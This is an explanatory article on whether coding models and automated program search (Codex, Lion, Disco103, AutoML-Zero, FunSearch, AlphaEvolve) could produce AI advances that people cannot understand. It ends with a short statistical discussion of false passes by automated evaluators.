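# Can coding models produce AI breakthroughs that humans cannot understand, and what would that take?

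## What is the claim, and which parts of an AI system are made of code?

Coding models are language models trained heavily on programs and programming tasks. They now write much of the code that AI companies use to build their next systems. Because an AI system is partly a program, a coding model can work on the code behind its own successor. Some researchers expect this work to produce designs and training methods that people cannot understand. Others see coding models as a faster kind of programming tool, with people still supplying the ideas.

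A comment on an internet forum states the claim in its simplest form, as a program that repeats three steps. The program uses Codex, a model that OpenAI introduced in 2021 to write code.

1. Run Codex on its own source code, with a request to make the model perform better and more efficiently.
2. Train a new version of Codex with the changed code.
3. Run tests and benchmarks on the new version, keep it if it really is better, and start again.

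The commenter meant this as a concrete picture of an "intelligence explosion", a runaway growth in machine ability, and acknowledged that Codex was nowhere near good enough for it. The benchmarks would also need very difficult tasks to measure gains late in the process. But the commenter saw no reason why this would require a different kind of model.

### How a language model comes to write programs

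A language model is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations with billions of adjustable numbers called *weights*. The network takes in text as a series of tokens (words or fragments of words) and returns a probability for every token that might come next. At first the weights are random, so the predictions are useless. The training program then feeds in a passage, compares the prediction with the actual next token, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. *Understanding AI*, an introduction on a developer's website, likens this to a big loop that runs many times and adjusts the weights a little on each pass. Because programs are text, a network that predicts Python well can also write it, by picking a likely token, adding it to the text and predicting again.

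OpenAI made Codex in this way. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), Chen, Tworek and colleagues took general language models of up to 12 billion weights and trained them further on 159 gigabytes of Python from public repositories on GitHub, a code-sharing site. They tested the results on HumanEval, a set of 164 small programming problems that they wrote by hand because GitHub already held solutions to many published ones. Each problem gives the opening line of a function and a description of what the function should do. Unit tests, 7.7 per problem on average, then check whether the finished program behaves correctly. Codex solved 28.8 percent of the problems on the first try, while GPT-3, OpenAI's general model, solved none.

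With 100 tries at each problem, Codex produced at least one passing program for 70.2 percent of them. Both scores come from the same model, and the difference comes from having tests that can pick out a success. For one sample problem in the paper, a single try has a 0.5 percent chance of passing. A hundred tries raise the chance of at least one pass to about 39 percent, but this is useful only to someone who can tell which programs work.

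Developers can also use such tests to change the model. In training on *verifiable rewards*, the model attempts a programming task, an automatic check runs its program, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. This rewards any program that passes, even if no programmer has written anything like it. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, concludes that training a model on its own output works where a machine can check the answers, as in code and mathematics, and degrades elsewhere.

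To run the Codex loop, a model has to start the training job, read the error message when the job crashes, and try again, so it can't stop after one answer. An *agent* is a model that can do this because it uses tools in a loop to write code, execute it, read the result and choose the next step. The *harness* is the ordinary code around the model that manages its prompts, memory, tools and search.

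### What the loop can edit

The first step of the loop sounds like an instruction to edit Codex. Most of Codex, however, is not in its source code.

| Part | What it is | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The arrangement of computations in the network, which stays fixed during training | Programmers write it, and so can a coding model |
| Training code | The programs that prepare data, define the objective and adjust the weights | Programmers write it, and so can a coding model |
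| Data | Text, programs, and tasks with automatic checks | People wrote much of it; programs collect and filter it, and models generate a growing share |
| Weights | The billions of numbers that determine what the network computes | Training sets them, and nobody writes them |
| Harness | The code that turns a model into an agent | Programmers write it, and an agent can edit it |
| Evaluator | The automatic test that decides whether a new version is better | Usually programmers write it |

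The code that defines an architecture can fit into a few hundred lines, which a programmer can read in an afternoon. The weights of the largest Codex model would take up about 24 gigabytes at two bytes per number, and a person would learn almost nothing by reading them, because no single number stands for a rule of Python or a fact about the world. To find out why a trained network gives a certain answer, researchers have to experiment on it, and they recover only parts of the explanation.

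People can therefore understand a network's source code without understanding the network. OpenAI's engineers could explain the training code of Codex line by line and still be unable to say how the network came to write a particular function. An opaque network is not a sign of a breakthrough, because people have for years built networks they cannot read, using designs they invented themselves. For a breakthrough to be beyond human understanding, people would have to be unable to understand the new architecture or training method and why it works.

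The split between code and weights also determines how quickly an edit can take effect. A change to the harness takes effect immediately. Chen, Wang and Qu call this the most concrete form of an agent rewriting itself, because the harness is open to inspection and an agent can alter it like any other program. A change to the architecture or the training code does not change the existing weights, so someone has to train a new network to find out whether it helped. Chen, Tworek and colleagues, for example, trained Codex on 100 billion tokens. Unless small trial runs can stand in for full ones, the second step of the loop takes most of the time and money.

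Some of the code sits below the network's design. *Kernels* are small programs that carry out a network's arithmetic on a particular kind of chip. In an investor video from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, co-founder Tom Brown says one of those models got Claude running on AMD chips in three days, porting or writing nearly all of the kernels (transcribed in Willison, 2026). He says this job used to take dozens of engineers months. Such work makes computing cheaper, but a network computes much the same thing on a new chip as on the old one.

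*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides AI development into engineers' tasks and scientists' tasks. Engineers implement experiments, watch for crashes, fix bugs and build datasets. Scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprises and decide which ideas deserve computing time. The Codex loop covers the scientists' tasks in only one line, the request to improve. The Institute for Progress (2026), an American think tank, makes nearly the same division, between software engineering and "research taste". It finds signs of fast improvement in both, with clearer evidence for engineering.

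### Good's machine and Trazzi's engineers

The argument is much older than coding models. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the mathematician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design even better machines. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow, and the phrase comes from this paper.

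Good's argument gets much of its force from its definition, because a machine that beats people at everything also beats them at designing machines. A coding model may program superbly and still lack other skills needed to design AI. The Codex loop therefore has to assume, as Good did not, that programming guided by a benchmark is enough to design AI.

When Codex came out, Trazzi (2021) made a more modest argument in *The Codex Skeptic FAQ*, which answered programmers who did not expect code generation to affect their work. Some of them held that language models bring the full automation of programming no closer. Trazzi thought this view was too linear, because the models already made the engineers who build such models slightly more productive, for instance when they had to use an unfamiliar programming interface. Investment in code generation therefore produced better tools for improving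 code generation. Trazzi answered the objection that a model does not do the hard thinking by saying that thinking about a design takes many rounds of coding.

Readers questioned how much this feedback mattered. One suspected that better data would matter far more than faster engineers, and Trazzi accepted that code written by Codex would add nothing to its training set. Another said that many things might make programmers more productive, including better nootropics (drugs meant to sharpen the mind), and that it was a stretch to say they all bring full automation closer. This commenter thought an enormous productivity gain from Codex would be a reason to expect full automation soon, but mostly because it would suggest that Codex itself could improve that far, and only in small part because it would speed up OpenAI's own programmers.

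People can draw two inferences from a useful coding tool. The first is that engineers will work faster, so better models will arrive sooner. The second is that the tool's usefulness shows how good the model already is. Data from ordinary software firms suggest that the first inference is only partly right. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms as they adopted coding assistants and agents. Both raised coding productivity, but the gains did not fully carry over into software output. With agents, the obstacle was code review, which took longer and sent back a larger share of changes for revision. An AI laboratory may have different bottlenecks, but it also has to check what its agents write.

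The tools themselves have changed beyond recognition since that exchange. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts Claude's share of the code that the company merged in May 2026 at more than 80 percent, and Google's chief executive put AI's share of the company's new code at 75 percent in April, subject to engineers' approval, as EconoTimes (2026), in *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, reported. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's agents can now carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities and often have to step in on the longer tasks. (OpenAI has meanwhile reused the name Codex for its coding agent, a much more capable system than the model of 2021.)

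### Recursive self-improvement and the four claims

What the Codex loop describes is usually called *recursive self-improvement*, but writers use the term for different things. Willison uses it loosely to mean that AI systems help train their successors, which is already happening. Anthropic keeps the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and reports that it has not reached that point. In the stricter sense that matters for the dispute, an AI system improves AI systems and the improved system is better at making the next improvement. An explosion depends on that last condition, which neither Willison's definition nor Anthropic's includes. A system might build its successors unaided for decades while each gain came harder than the last.

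Chen, Wang and Qu also distinguish two kinds of self-improvement by who defines "better". In *bounded self-refinement*, a system improves against a fixed, external evaluator. In the open-ended kind, it also changes the criteria or the mechanism of improvement. The Codex loop, as the commenter wrote it, is bounded because its benchmark comes from outside. Once a new version gets full marks, the loop has no way to choose between candidates. Asking for very difficult tasks at the start delays this but doesn't prevent it.

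The loop also combines four claims, each of which needs its own evidence. The second depends on the first, but the third and fourth could each be true without the other. A laboratory could speed up through many small improvements that any engineer can follow, and a model could find one baffling design that leads to no further advances.

1. A model can write working AI code. Tests and daily use can establish this, and in 2026 they do.

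2. A model can find something new and better. Here the result has to beat the best existing method in a fair trial, and someone has to check that the idea was not already in the literature. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up a program that trains a small network. Claude Mythos Preview made the program about 52 times faster in April 2026, where a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a factor of four. The program is certainly better, but the timing alone cannot show whether any of the techniques were new.

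3. People cannot understand what the model found. This is a claim about people as much as about machines, so the evidence has to include specialists who studied the result and failed to explain it. Failure also comes in degrees, from a result that nobody has read to one whose explanation no person could grasp.

4. Each gain makes the next one easier. No single discovery can show this, however strange or valuable it is. It takes a series of gains, together with a record of the labour and computing that each one cost, and the participants in the Georgetown workshop disagreed about whether such a series would speed up or level off.

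## What would it mean for a breakthrough to be beyond human understanding?

A person can fail to understand a machine's discovery for three reasons. The discovery is *unread* if nobody has studied it yet, *unexplained* if specialists have studied it and still cannot say why it works, and *ungraspable* if no person could understand the explanation, even with good teaching and plenty of time. Ten thousand lines of training code that an agent wrote overnight are unread, but a few engineers could study them in a month. Explaining an unexplained result requires an idea that nobody has had yet.

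Calling a result ungraspable means that no possible explanation would let people understand it, which is a much stronger claim than saying that nobody has read or explained it yet. One good explanation would refute the claim, but no number of failed attempts would prove it, because an explanation nobody has thought of might still work.

People can often verify and use a result that they do not understand. Engineers can verify a new training method by training one network with it and one without it, then comparing the scores, and they can use it by copying the code. To understand it, they would also have to know why it works and where it will fail. *The Industrialization of Research* (Jeannot, 2026) compares this to chess, where grandmasters cannot always explain why an engine plays a move but trust the move because the engine wins.

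Checks are weaker in machine learning than in mathematics. A correct proof establishes a theorem for every case the theorem covers, but a test of a training method covers only the networks and tasks that somebody tried. Without an explanation of why the method works, engineers have little basis for predicting whether it will work on a larger network or a different task.

### People already use designs that they cannot explain

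Most current language models use an architecture called the *transformer*. Some of its layers combine information from different positions in a text, and others, the feed-forward layers, process each position separately. An ordinary feed-forward layer multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W, replaces negative numbers with zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix:

max(0, xW) W₂

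A *gated* layer computes another product, xV, and multiplies the two sets of numbers together, entry by entry, before the final matrix:

(max(0, xW) ⊗ xV) W₂

One set of numbers can turn the other up or down. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, Shazeer (2020) at Google tried several versions of this layer, with other functions in place of the maximum. A gated layer has three matrices instead of two, so Shazeer made it narrower to keep the number of weights and the amount of arithmetic the same as in the ordinary layer. On a task of filling in missing text, the best gated layer had a log-perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 1.633, compared with 1.677 for the ordinary layer. Shazeer offers no explanation for the gain, writing that "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence."

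Developers adopted gated layers anyway, and they are now common in open language models. Six years later, *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) offered a partial explanation, based on two-layer networks in a simplified setting where the mathematics of training is tractable. Such a network corrects some of its errors quickly and others slowly, and the *condition number* measures how uneven the speeds are. For n training examples of d numbers each, the condition number grows in proportion to n/d in an ordinary network but only n/d² in a gated one. A lower condition number means fewer training steps, so the gated network learns faster. Experiments with larger networks, including GPT-2, suggested that gating hardly changes the gap between performance on training data and on new data. The proof assumes random inputs and only two layers, so it does not yet explain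 a full language model.

Shazeer's layer fits on one line, and any engineer can read it. A 1990s experiment shows even more clearly how little reading a design may help. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1997), at the University of Sussex, used artificial evolution to design a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz signal from a 10 kHz one. The circuit ran on a reconfigurable chip, whose cells and connections software can rearrange. The evolutionary program loaded each candidate into a real chip, measured its performance and bred new candidates from the better ones. According to the electronics magazine Elektor (*Circuit Shorts*, 2021), thousands of generations produced a circuit that did the task without a clock or any external components.

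Thompson could see every connection in the circuit. Holding a cell at a constant value and checking whether performance drops shows whether that cell matters. Some cells turned out to be necessary even though no path of connections linked them to the working part of the circuit. Their influence must have travelled through the physical behaviour of the chip, which a wiring diagram leaves out and conventional digital designers avoid relying on. This behaviour is ordinary electronics, and nothing about the case suggests that people could never work out the explanation.

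### Lion, line by line

An *optimizer* is the part of the training code that calculates how to change each weight. It uses the *gradient*, which measures, for each weight, how much the error would rise if that weight increased slightly. AdamW, which was designed by people, has long been the usual optimizer for large networks. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) looked for a better one by starting from AdamW and using program search, in which a computer repeatedly alters and tests programs. The result was Lion, short for "EvoLved Sign Momentum".

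The search produced a messy program. It limited the size of the gradient, took its arcsine, and calculated a hyperbolic cosine that the next training step overwrote. It also found the sign of a number indirectly, by squaring the number, taking the square root and dividing the original number by the result. The researchers deleted the cosine, which had no effect, and removed the limit and the arcsine after finding that this did not reduce quality. After further rearranging, six lines remained. In them, `interp(x, y, a)` means (1 − a)x + ay.

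| Line of Lion | What it does |
|---|---|
| `update = interp(gradient, momentum, 0.9)` | Mixes one part of the current gradient with nine parts of *momentum*, a running average of earlier gradients |
| `update = sign(update)` | Keeps only the direction: +1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one |
| `momentum = interp(gradient, momentum, 0.99)` | Updates the running average for the next step, giving the new gradient a weight of 1 percent |
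| `weight_decay = weight * λ` | Calculates a pull towards zero, which is stronger for larger weights |
| `update = update + weight_decay` | Adds this pull to the direction |
| `update = update * lr` | Multiplies by the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step |

The training program then subtracts the update from the weight. Suppose a weight is 0.5, its gradient is 2, its momentum is −0.1, λ is 0.1 and the learning rate is 0.0001. The first line gives 0.2 − 0.09 = 0.11, and the second turns this into +1. The momentum becomes 0.02 − 0.099 = −0.079. The pull towards zero adds 0.05, so the update is 1.05 × 0.0001, and the weight falls from 0.5 to 0.499895. A gradient of 200 would have changed the weight by the same amount.

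AdamW, by contrast, takes account of size by storing a second running average, of squared gradients, and using it to scale the step for each weight. Lion doesn't store this average, so it needs less memory. An image model that needed at least 16 chips to train with AdamW needed 8 with Lion. On ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, the same model was 77.4 percent accurate when trained with Lion, up from 75.5 percent with AdamW. But in language models of up to 7.5 billion weights, Lion produced the same prediction error as Adafactor, an established optimizer, though Lion's models did slightly better on a set of language tasks.

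Everyone could therefore read Lion, and anyone with enough chips could verify it, but that did not explain why it worked. Chen, Liang and colleagues suggested that taking the sign adds noise, which stops a network from fitting its training data too closely. As evidence, they noted that the image model made more errors on its training data with Lion than with AdamW, but fewer on new images. This intuition was reasonable, but it did not establish what problem Lion solves or whether Lion solves it reliably.

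Eight months later, Chen, Liu and colleagues, in *Lion Secretly Solves Constrained Optimization, as Lyapunov Predicts*, supplied a theory. They proved that Lion looks for the weights with the lowest error, subject to a limit on how large any weight may be. If f(x) is the error of a network with weights x, Lion solves

minimise f(x), with every weight between −1/λ and 1/λ.

The limit follows from the lines in the table. Each step changes a weight w by −lr × (s + λw), where s is the sign from the second line and is always between −1 and 1. If w is greater than 1/λ, then λw is greater than 1, so s + λw is positive for any gradient and the weight has to shrink. A weight below −1/λ has to rise for the same reason. When the researchers trained an image network with λ set to 10, all its weights were between −0.1 and 0.1 after about 200 steps.

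It is harder to prove that Lion then finds a low error within these limits. Chen, Liu and colleagues constructed a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity that can only fall as a system runs and so shows that the system settles down. Their function combines the network's error with a term for the momentum. They proved that in an idealised version of Lion that moves continuously, the function keeps falling until it reaches a local minimum, and they gave a parallel analysis for separate steps. They found the function by working backwards from the inequalities they needed, with "some guesswork".

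The theory is also useful for choosing λ. A small λ keeps the best solution inside the limits and mainly speeds up training, while a λ that is too large excludes the best solution and raises the training error. The theory does not prove that Lion's networks should do better on new images, so part of Lion's success is still unexplained.

Lion has since helped people understand Muon, a newer optimizer designed by humans. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that Muon belongs to the same mathematical family as Lion and limits the weights in a related way. There is also some evidence that Lion's use of signs was not just luck, because a separate evolutionary search in *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) also arrived at sign-based updates, though it kept some of the scaling that Lion drops.

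### A learning rule in the form of a neural network

Lion could be analysed this way because it is a short program. Chen, Liang and colleagues chose to search among programs partly because people find them easier to analyse than neural networks. Such a search takes a lot of compute in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards. Lion's search had to evaluate tens of thousands of programs, and *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) points out that evaluating a reinforcement learning rule usually requires compute-heavy simulation. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a neural network as the learning rule instead (*Nature*, 2025).

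A learning rule determines how an agent changes with experience. In DQN, a well-known rule, the agent predicts how much reward each action will eventually bring. After each action, the rule moves the prediction towards the reward just received plus the predicted value of what comes next. People decided what the prediction should mean and wrote the formula for correcting it.

Oh and colleagues left both to an automated process. Their agents produce extra predictions that have no assigned meaning. A second network, the *meta-network*, takes in an agent's actions, rewards and predictions, and produces targets for its behaviour and predictions. The agent adjusts its weights to come closer to these targets. The meta-network starts with random weights. Many agents play different games with the same meta-network, and the training program calculates how to change the meta-network's weights so that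 the agents earn more reward. Repeating this gradually turns the meta-network into a working rule. The researchers then freeze it and use it to train new agents from scratch.

They discovered one rule, Disco57, from 57 Atari games and tested it on two other collections of games. They then added these collections to the training set to produce a second rule, Disco103. They also tested both rules on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, which were not used to discover either rule. Across these tests, the rules beat or came close to the best existing methods, and they improved as the training games became more numerous and varied.

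<br>

The researchers know exactly how they obtained Disco103 and have released all its weights, but they can explain much less about how it works. They report that the extra predictions capture events in the fairly near future, such as large rewards and changes in how random the agent's choices will be. This explains what some of the numbers relate to, but people know much more about Lion, for which they have a formula and a proof of what the rule achieves.

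Other researchers have to find the limits of the Disco103 rule by experiment. Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, used it to train small agents on six tasks. It beat DQN on the Atari games Qbert and Seaquest but did worse on the other four tasks. Gaspard's agents were much smaller than DeepMind's and had far less training, so this does not contradict the original results, but nobody could have predicted the outcome from the rule's weights. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) raises the open question of how the rule behaves when an agent has to cooperate with a partner that is also learning.

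### Could an explanation be out of reach for everyone?

In all these cases, people could verify a result before they could explain it. A test may take hours or days, whereas the explanation of Lion took eight months and the partial explanation of gated layers took six years. If machines produce discoveries faster, the backlog of unread or unexplained results will grow. But people might still be able to understand any one of those results if they gave it enough attention.

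Jeannot fears that, worse than creating a backlog, a machine might build a theory from intermediate concepts that no person chose. The theory could predict experiments very accurately, yet human scientists might not understand it and would need AI to explain what AI had found. In *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) consider a similar possibility in physics, that some discoveries might depend on new kinds of mathematics that AI systems could communicate to each other but not explain to people. Attempts at human understanding might then only slow progress. They call this possibility provocative, but still hold that physics needs explicit theories that experiments can refute.

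Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, also take a mathematical argument that some things must escape human description and apply it to the concepts a language model might use internally. Every description is a finite string of symbols, so one could in principle number all descriptions 1, 2, 3 and so on. If a network could be in infinitely many internal states, there would be too many ways of dividing those states into two groups to number like this, so some divisions would have no description.

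The argument does not apply to real machines, as Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge. A real network stores numbers with limited precision, so it has a finite number of states, N, and 2^N ways of dividing them. Each division has a description, if only an impossibly long list, and nearly all of them are arbitrary divisions that the network never uses. A new AI design is also finite, because someone has to store it as a program or a file of weights. The remaining worry is that the shortest satisfactory explanation of some design may be too long for anyone to take in.

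As evidence that a result is beyond human understanding, Pierucci and colleagues would look for a structure that researchers can reliably locate, that has repeatable effects when they alter it, and that still resists every attempt at a stable description. Thompson's unconnected cells would have met the first two conditions. This is a good test of whether a result is unexplained. Showing that people cannot understand it would also require repeated failures by people with the right training and help from AI systems that teach well, plus some reason to believe that no short explanation exists. The absence of a short explanation is hard to establish even in theory. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin proved that for any fixed set of consistent axioms, there is some length such that the axioms can never prove that a particular object's shortest description is longer than that length. This rules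 out the most direct way to prove that a design cannot be condensed, though even a short description might baffle people.

One reason to doubt that anything is beyond human understanding is that people learn. Park (2026), in *Automation Without Understanding*, describes a small network that researchers trained on modular arithmetic, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 5 makes 2. When they took it apart, they found that it used Fourier analysis to turn addition into rotation around a circle. Park argues that they could decode it only because they already knew this mathematics. What people can understand therefore depends partly on their education and on concepts that earlier generations took a long time to develop.

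People can also simplify what AI produces. Researchers simplified Lion before anyone had a theory of it, and mathematicians have simplified AI-produced proofs. Even a rule in the form of a neural network may have a simple core. In an earlier project, researchers studied a network that had learned part of a reinforcement learning rule and used what they saw to write an ordinary formula that also performed very well. Nobody has yet done this for Disco103.

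Breaking an explanation into steps may not make it understandable, because a reader can check every step of a long argument and still not see why the conclusion holds. Simplifying the design can also fail to help. It worked for Lion because the arcsine and the other deleted parts contributed nothing that the researchers could measure. If a design's performance depended on thousands of small, interdependent details, every deletion would make it worse, and an explanation of the simplified version would leave out much of what made the original good.

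Whether people can understand AI breakthroughs therefore depends largely on whether good AI designs tend to be simple. Chen, Liang and colleagues suspected that simpler programs are more likely to keep working outside the small tests used to find them. If so, the discoveries that matter most for large networks should also be among the easier ones to explain. But this was an intuition about programs, and Disco103 works well in games it was never trained on even though no one has found a simple formula for it.

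## How can a model trained on existing code find something new?

A coding model learns by predicting programs that people wrote, so a single answer from it will usually repeat those programs or rearrange their parts. A model that imitates good programmers will mostly write what a good programmer would have written.

In principle, a model trained on existing code can still produce any program, including one that nobody has written, because it gives some probability to every possible next token. But programs better than all existing ones are very rare among its outputs, and the model cannot reliably identify them. *Program search* therefore adds an evaluator. The model generates many programs, the evaluator scores them, an archive keeps the best, and the next prompts include some of these so that the model can build on them.

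Saving partial successes greatly reduces the number of attempts a search needs. Suppose a much better program needs 15 separate improvements, and each one appears in one proposal in 1,000. A model that had to make all 15 at once would succeed about once in 10⁴⁵ attempts. If the archive saves each improvement as it comes, the search needs about 15,000 proposals. After the first few steps, the model is also editing programs that the search produced, rather than the kind of code it was trained on.

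### Searching with and without a language model

Selection can find good algorithms even without a trained model. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) searched for complete machine-learning algorithms, starting from empty programs. Each program had one part to set up the memory, one to make a prediction and one to learn from the correct answer. The programs could use 65 operations from roughly high-school mathematics, such as multiplying a vector by a number. The researchers deliberately left out derivatives and every concept from machine learning.

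In each cycle, the computer picked about ten programs at random from a population of 100 to 1,000. It copied the best of the ten, usually with a random change, and deleted the oldest program in the population. A change could add or remove an instruction, alter one of its inputs, or replace a whole part with random instructions. Nearly all random programs are useless. Even for fitting a linear formula to data with a reduced set of operations, only about one random program in 10 million beat the standard method.

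In one experiment, small neural networks generated the data, and the search could use only the operations that such networks need. The search rediscovered backpropagation, the standard way to work out how each weight contributed to an error. A harder experiment allowed many more operations, and the task was to tell two kinds of object apart in small photographs. The best algorithm it produced was 84.1 percent accurate, compared with 82.2 percent for a two-layer neural network designed by hand. That algorithm added noise to its inputs, scaled its gradients to a fixed length and made predictions with the sum of its weights from every training step.

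People already knew versions of all these techniques, so AutoML-Zero mainly rediscovered human ideas. But it had no human programs to imitate, so the ideas must have come from random changes and selection. The researchers also do not know why at least one of the evolved rules helped. When the task had ten kinds of object instead of two, 24 of 30 runs evolved a rule that set the learning rate from the average of the weights, while none of the 30 comparison runs did.

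Random editing is inefficient, and it worked for AutoML-Zero only because each processor core tested thousands of tiny programs a second. A language model has learned what working code looks like, so a much larger share of its edits make sense. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, a system that used a Google coding model to write the changes. A person supplied the evaluator and most of the program, and the search changed a single function of up to 10 or 20 lines. Each prompt showed the model two earlier versions of the function, the worse one first, and left the next version for it to complete.

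FunSearch's best-known result is a *cap set* of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any previously known. A cap set is a set of points on a grid, with three positions in each dimension, in which no three points lie on a line, including lines that leave one side of the grid and come back on the other. Finding it took about a million samples from the model, and only 4 of 140 runs succeeded. Romera-Paredes and colleagues argue that beating the best published result shows that the model did not retrieve the answer from its training data. They describe the model itself more modestly, as a source of varied, valid programs "with occasionally interesting ideas".

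### How AlphaEvolve works

In 2025, Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve, which uses stronger models than FunSearch and can change whole files with hundreds of lines of code. It needs thousands of samples rather than millions. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a five-step loop.

1. **A person sets the task.** The person writes an evaluator, usually a Python function that returns one or more scores, and a starting program. Special comments mark the blocks of code that the search may change. The starting program has to run, but it can be very poor.

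2. **The system builds a prompt.** It takes one program from the archive as the parent and adds several other earlier programs for inspiration, along with their scores. The person can include equations or research papers. A model can also suggest instructions for the prompt, and the system evolves these in an archive of their own.

3. **A model proposes an edit.** The original version used two Gemini models, a fast one for quantity and a stronger one for occasional better ideas. The model lists pieces of the parent's code together with their replacements. In the paper's illustration, the parent is a program that trains an image classifier. The model calls the network too simple, doubles its blocks of layers from three to six and switches to a different optimizer.

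4. **The evaluator scores the new program.** It can start with small, cheap tests and go on to harder ones only if the program does well. A single candidate can use around 100 hours of computing, spread over many machines.

5. **The archive stores the program and its scores.** It keeps several kinds of good program, partly in separate populations, so that one early success does not crowd out everything else. The system then returns to the second step.

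The weights of the Gemini models stay the same throughout. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) notes that this kind of search needs no training on the target problem. Whatever the system learns about the problem is in the archive and the prompts.

Novikov and colleagues tested how much the archive contributes by giving the model the same starting program every time. This version did significantly worse on both problems they tried, with the same amount of computing. A version with only a small model also did worse, so the search depends on good proposals as well as on selection. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports that a cheap model could beat the published record on an easy problem for a few dollars, although it needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one. On a harder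 problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate solutions.

### What AlphaEvolve has found

The best-known discovery concerns matrix multiplication, which makes up much of the computation in training and running neural networks. The ordinary way to multiply two 2×2 matrices uses eight multiplications, but in 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way that uses seven. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so applying Strassen's method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. For 56 years, nobody found a method for ordinary numbers that used fewer than 49 and could be applied to the blocks of larger matrices. AlphaEvolve found one that uses 48 multiplications of complex numbers.

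AlphaEvolve found the 48-multiplication method by evolving a program that searches for such methods, rather than by writing the method out directly. It started from a standard program that adjusts numbers step by step to reduce an error, and changed it over 15 rounds of editing. Many of the changes would look familiar to a machine-learning engineer, such as AdamW, random noise that fades as the run goes on, and a penalty that pushes the numbers towards whole or half values. The model did recombine known techniques, as you would expect from a model trained on existing code, but the resulting program found a multiplication method that could not have been in the training data, because nobody knew it.

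Other researchers extended the method. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) removed the need for complex numbers within weeks. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) gives a version that works in any number system that allows division by 2 and needs only 204 operations, such as additions, besides the multiplications.

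Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75 percent of them and beat it on about 20 percent. Some gains were tiny. On a problem posed by Paul Erdős, it lowered the best upper bound from 0.380926 to 0.380924. Georgiev and colleagues, who tried it on 67 problems, think experts using older methods could probably have matched some of the improvements. They think AlphaEvolve's main advantage is the range of problems it can be applied to, because a new one usually took no more than a few hours to set up.

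Google has also used AlphaEvolve on its own computing systems. The last row below comes from a follow-up, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), and the other rows come from Novikov and colleagues.

| System | What AlphaEvolve changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | The rule for assigning jobs to machines | Recovers 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources on average |
| Gemini training | The rule for dividing large matrix multiplications into smaller ones | A 23 percent average speedup of the kernel and 1 percent less training time |
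| A transformer in use | Low-level code for attention, the step that combines information across a text | 32 percent faster |
| Google's AI chips | An arithmetic circuit, from which it removed unnecessary bits | A valid saving, which other design tools also found |
| Spanner, a database | The rule for reorganising stored data | 20 percent less writing to storage for each request |

The data-centre rule is short enough to explain in full. Let c be the share of a machine's free processing power that a job would use, and m the share of its free memory. The rule gives each machine the score

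−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and prefers the highest. If a job would take half of each resource, the score is −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = −3. If it would take 80 percent of the processing power and 20 percent of the memory, the score is −(0.8 + 0.2 + 0.25 + 4) = −5.25. The rule therefore avoids machines where a job would use up one resource and leave the other stranded. Google chose it over a neural network partly because engineers could read it, debug it and predict what it would do.

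The shorter Gemini training time is a small but real case of a model helping to train its successors. Novikov and colleagues call such gains moderate and say that each round of feedback takes months. A year later, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool for designing its next AI chips, and that in two days it had found better rules for managing fast memory, work that used to take people months. The payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest transformers. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius announced in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (2026) that Google had made the system available to all its cloud customers in July.

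### False finds and reward hacking

Suppose one proposal in 1,000 is a real improvement. The probability that 5,000 independent proposals contain no improvement is 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7 percent, so the probability of at least one is about 99.3 percent. On average there will be five. However, a search that tests thousands of programs also gives its evaluator thousands of chances to make a mistake.

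If the evaluator passes every real improvement but also wrongly passes 1 percent of the other programs, about 50 false finds will accompany the 5 real ones. A program that passes then has only a 9 percent chance of being a real improvement. Retesting the passing programs once, independently and with the same error rate, reduces the expected number of false finds to about 0.5 and raises that chance to about 91 percent.

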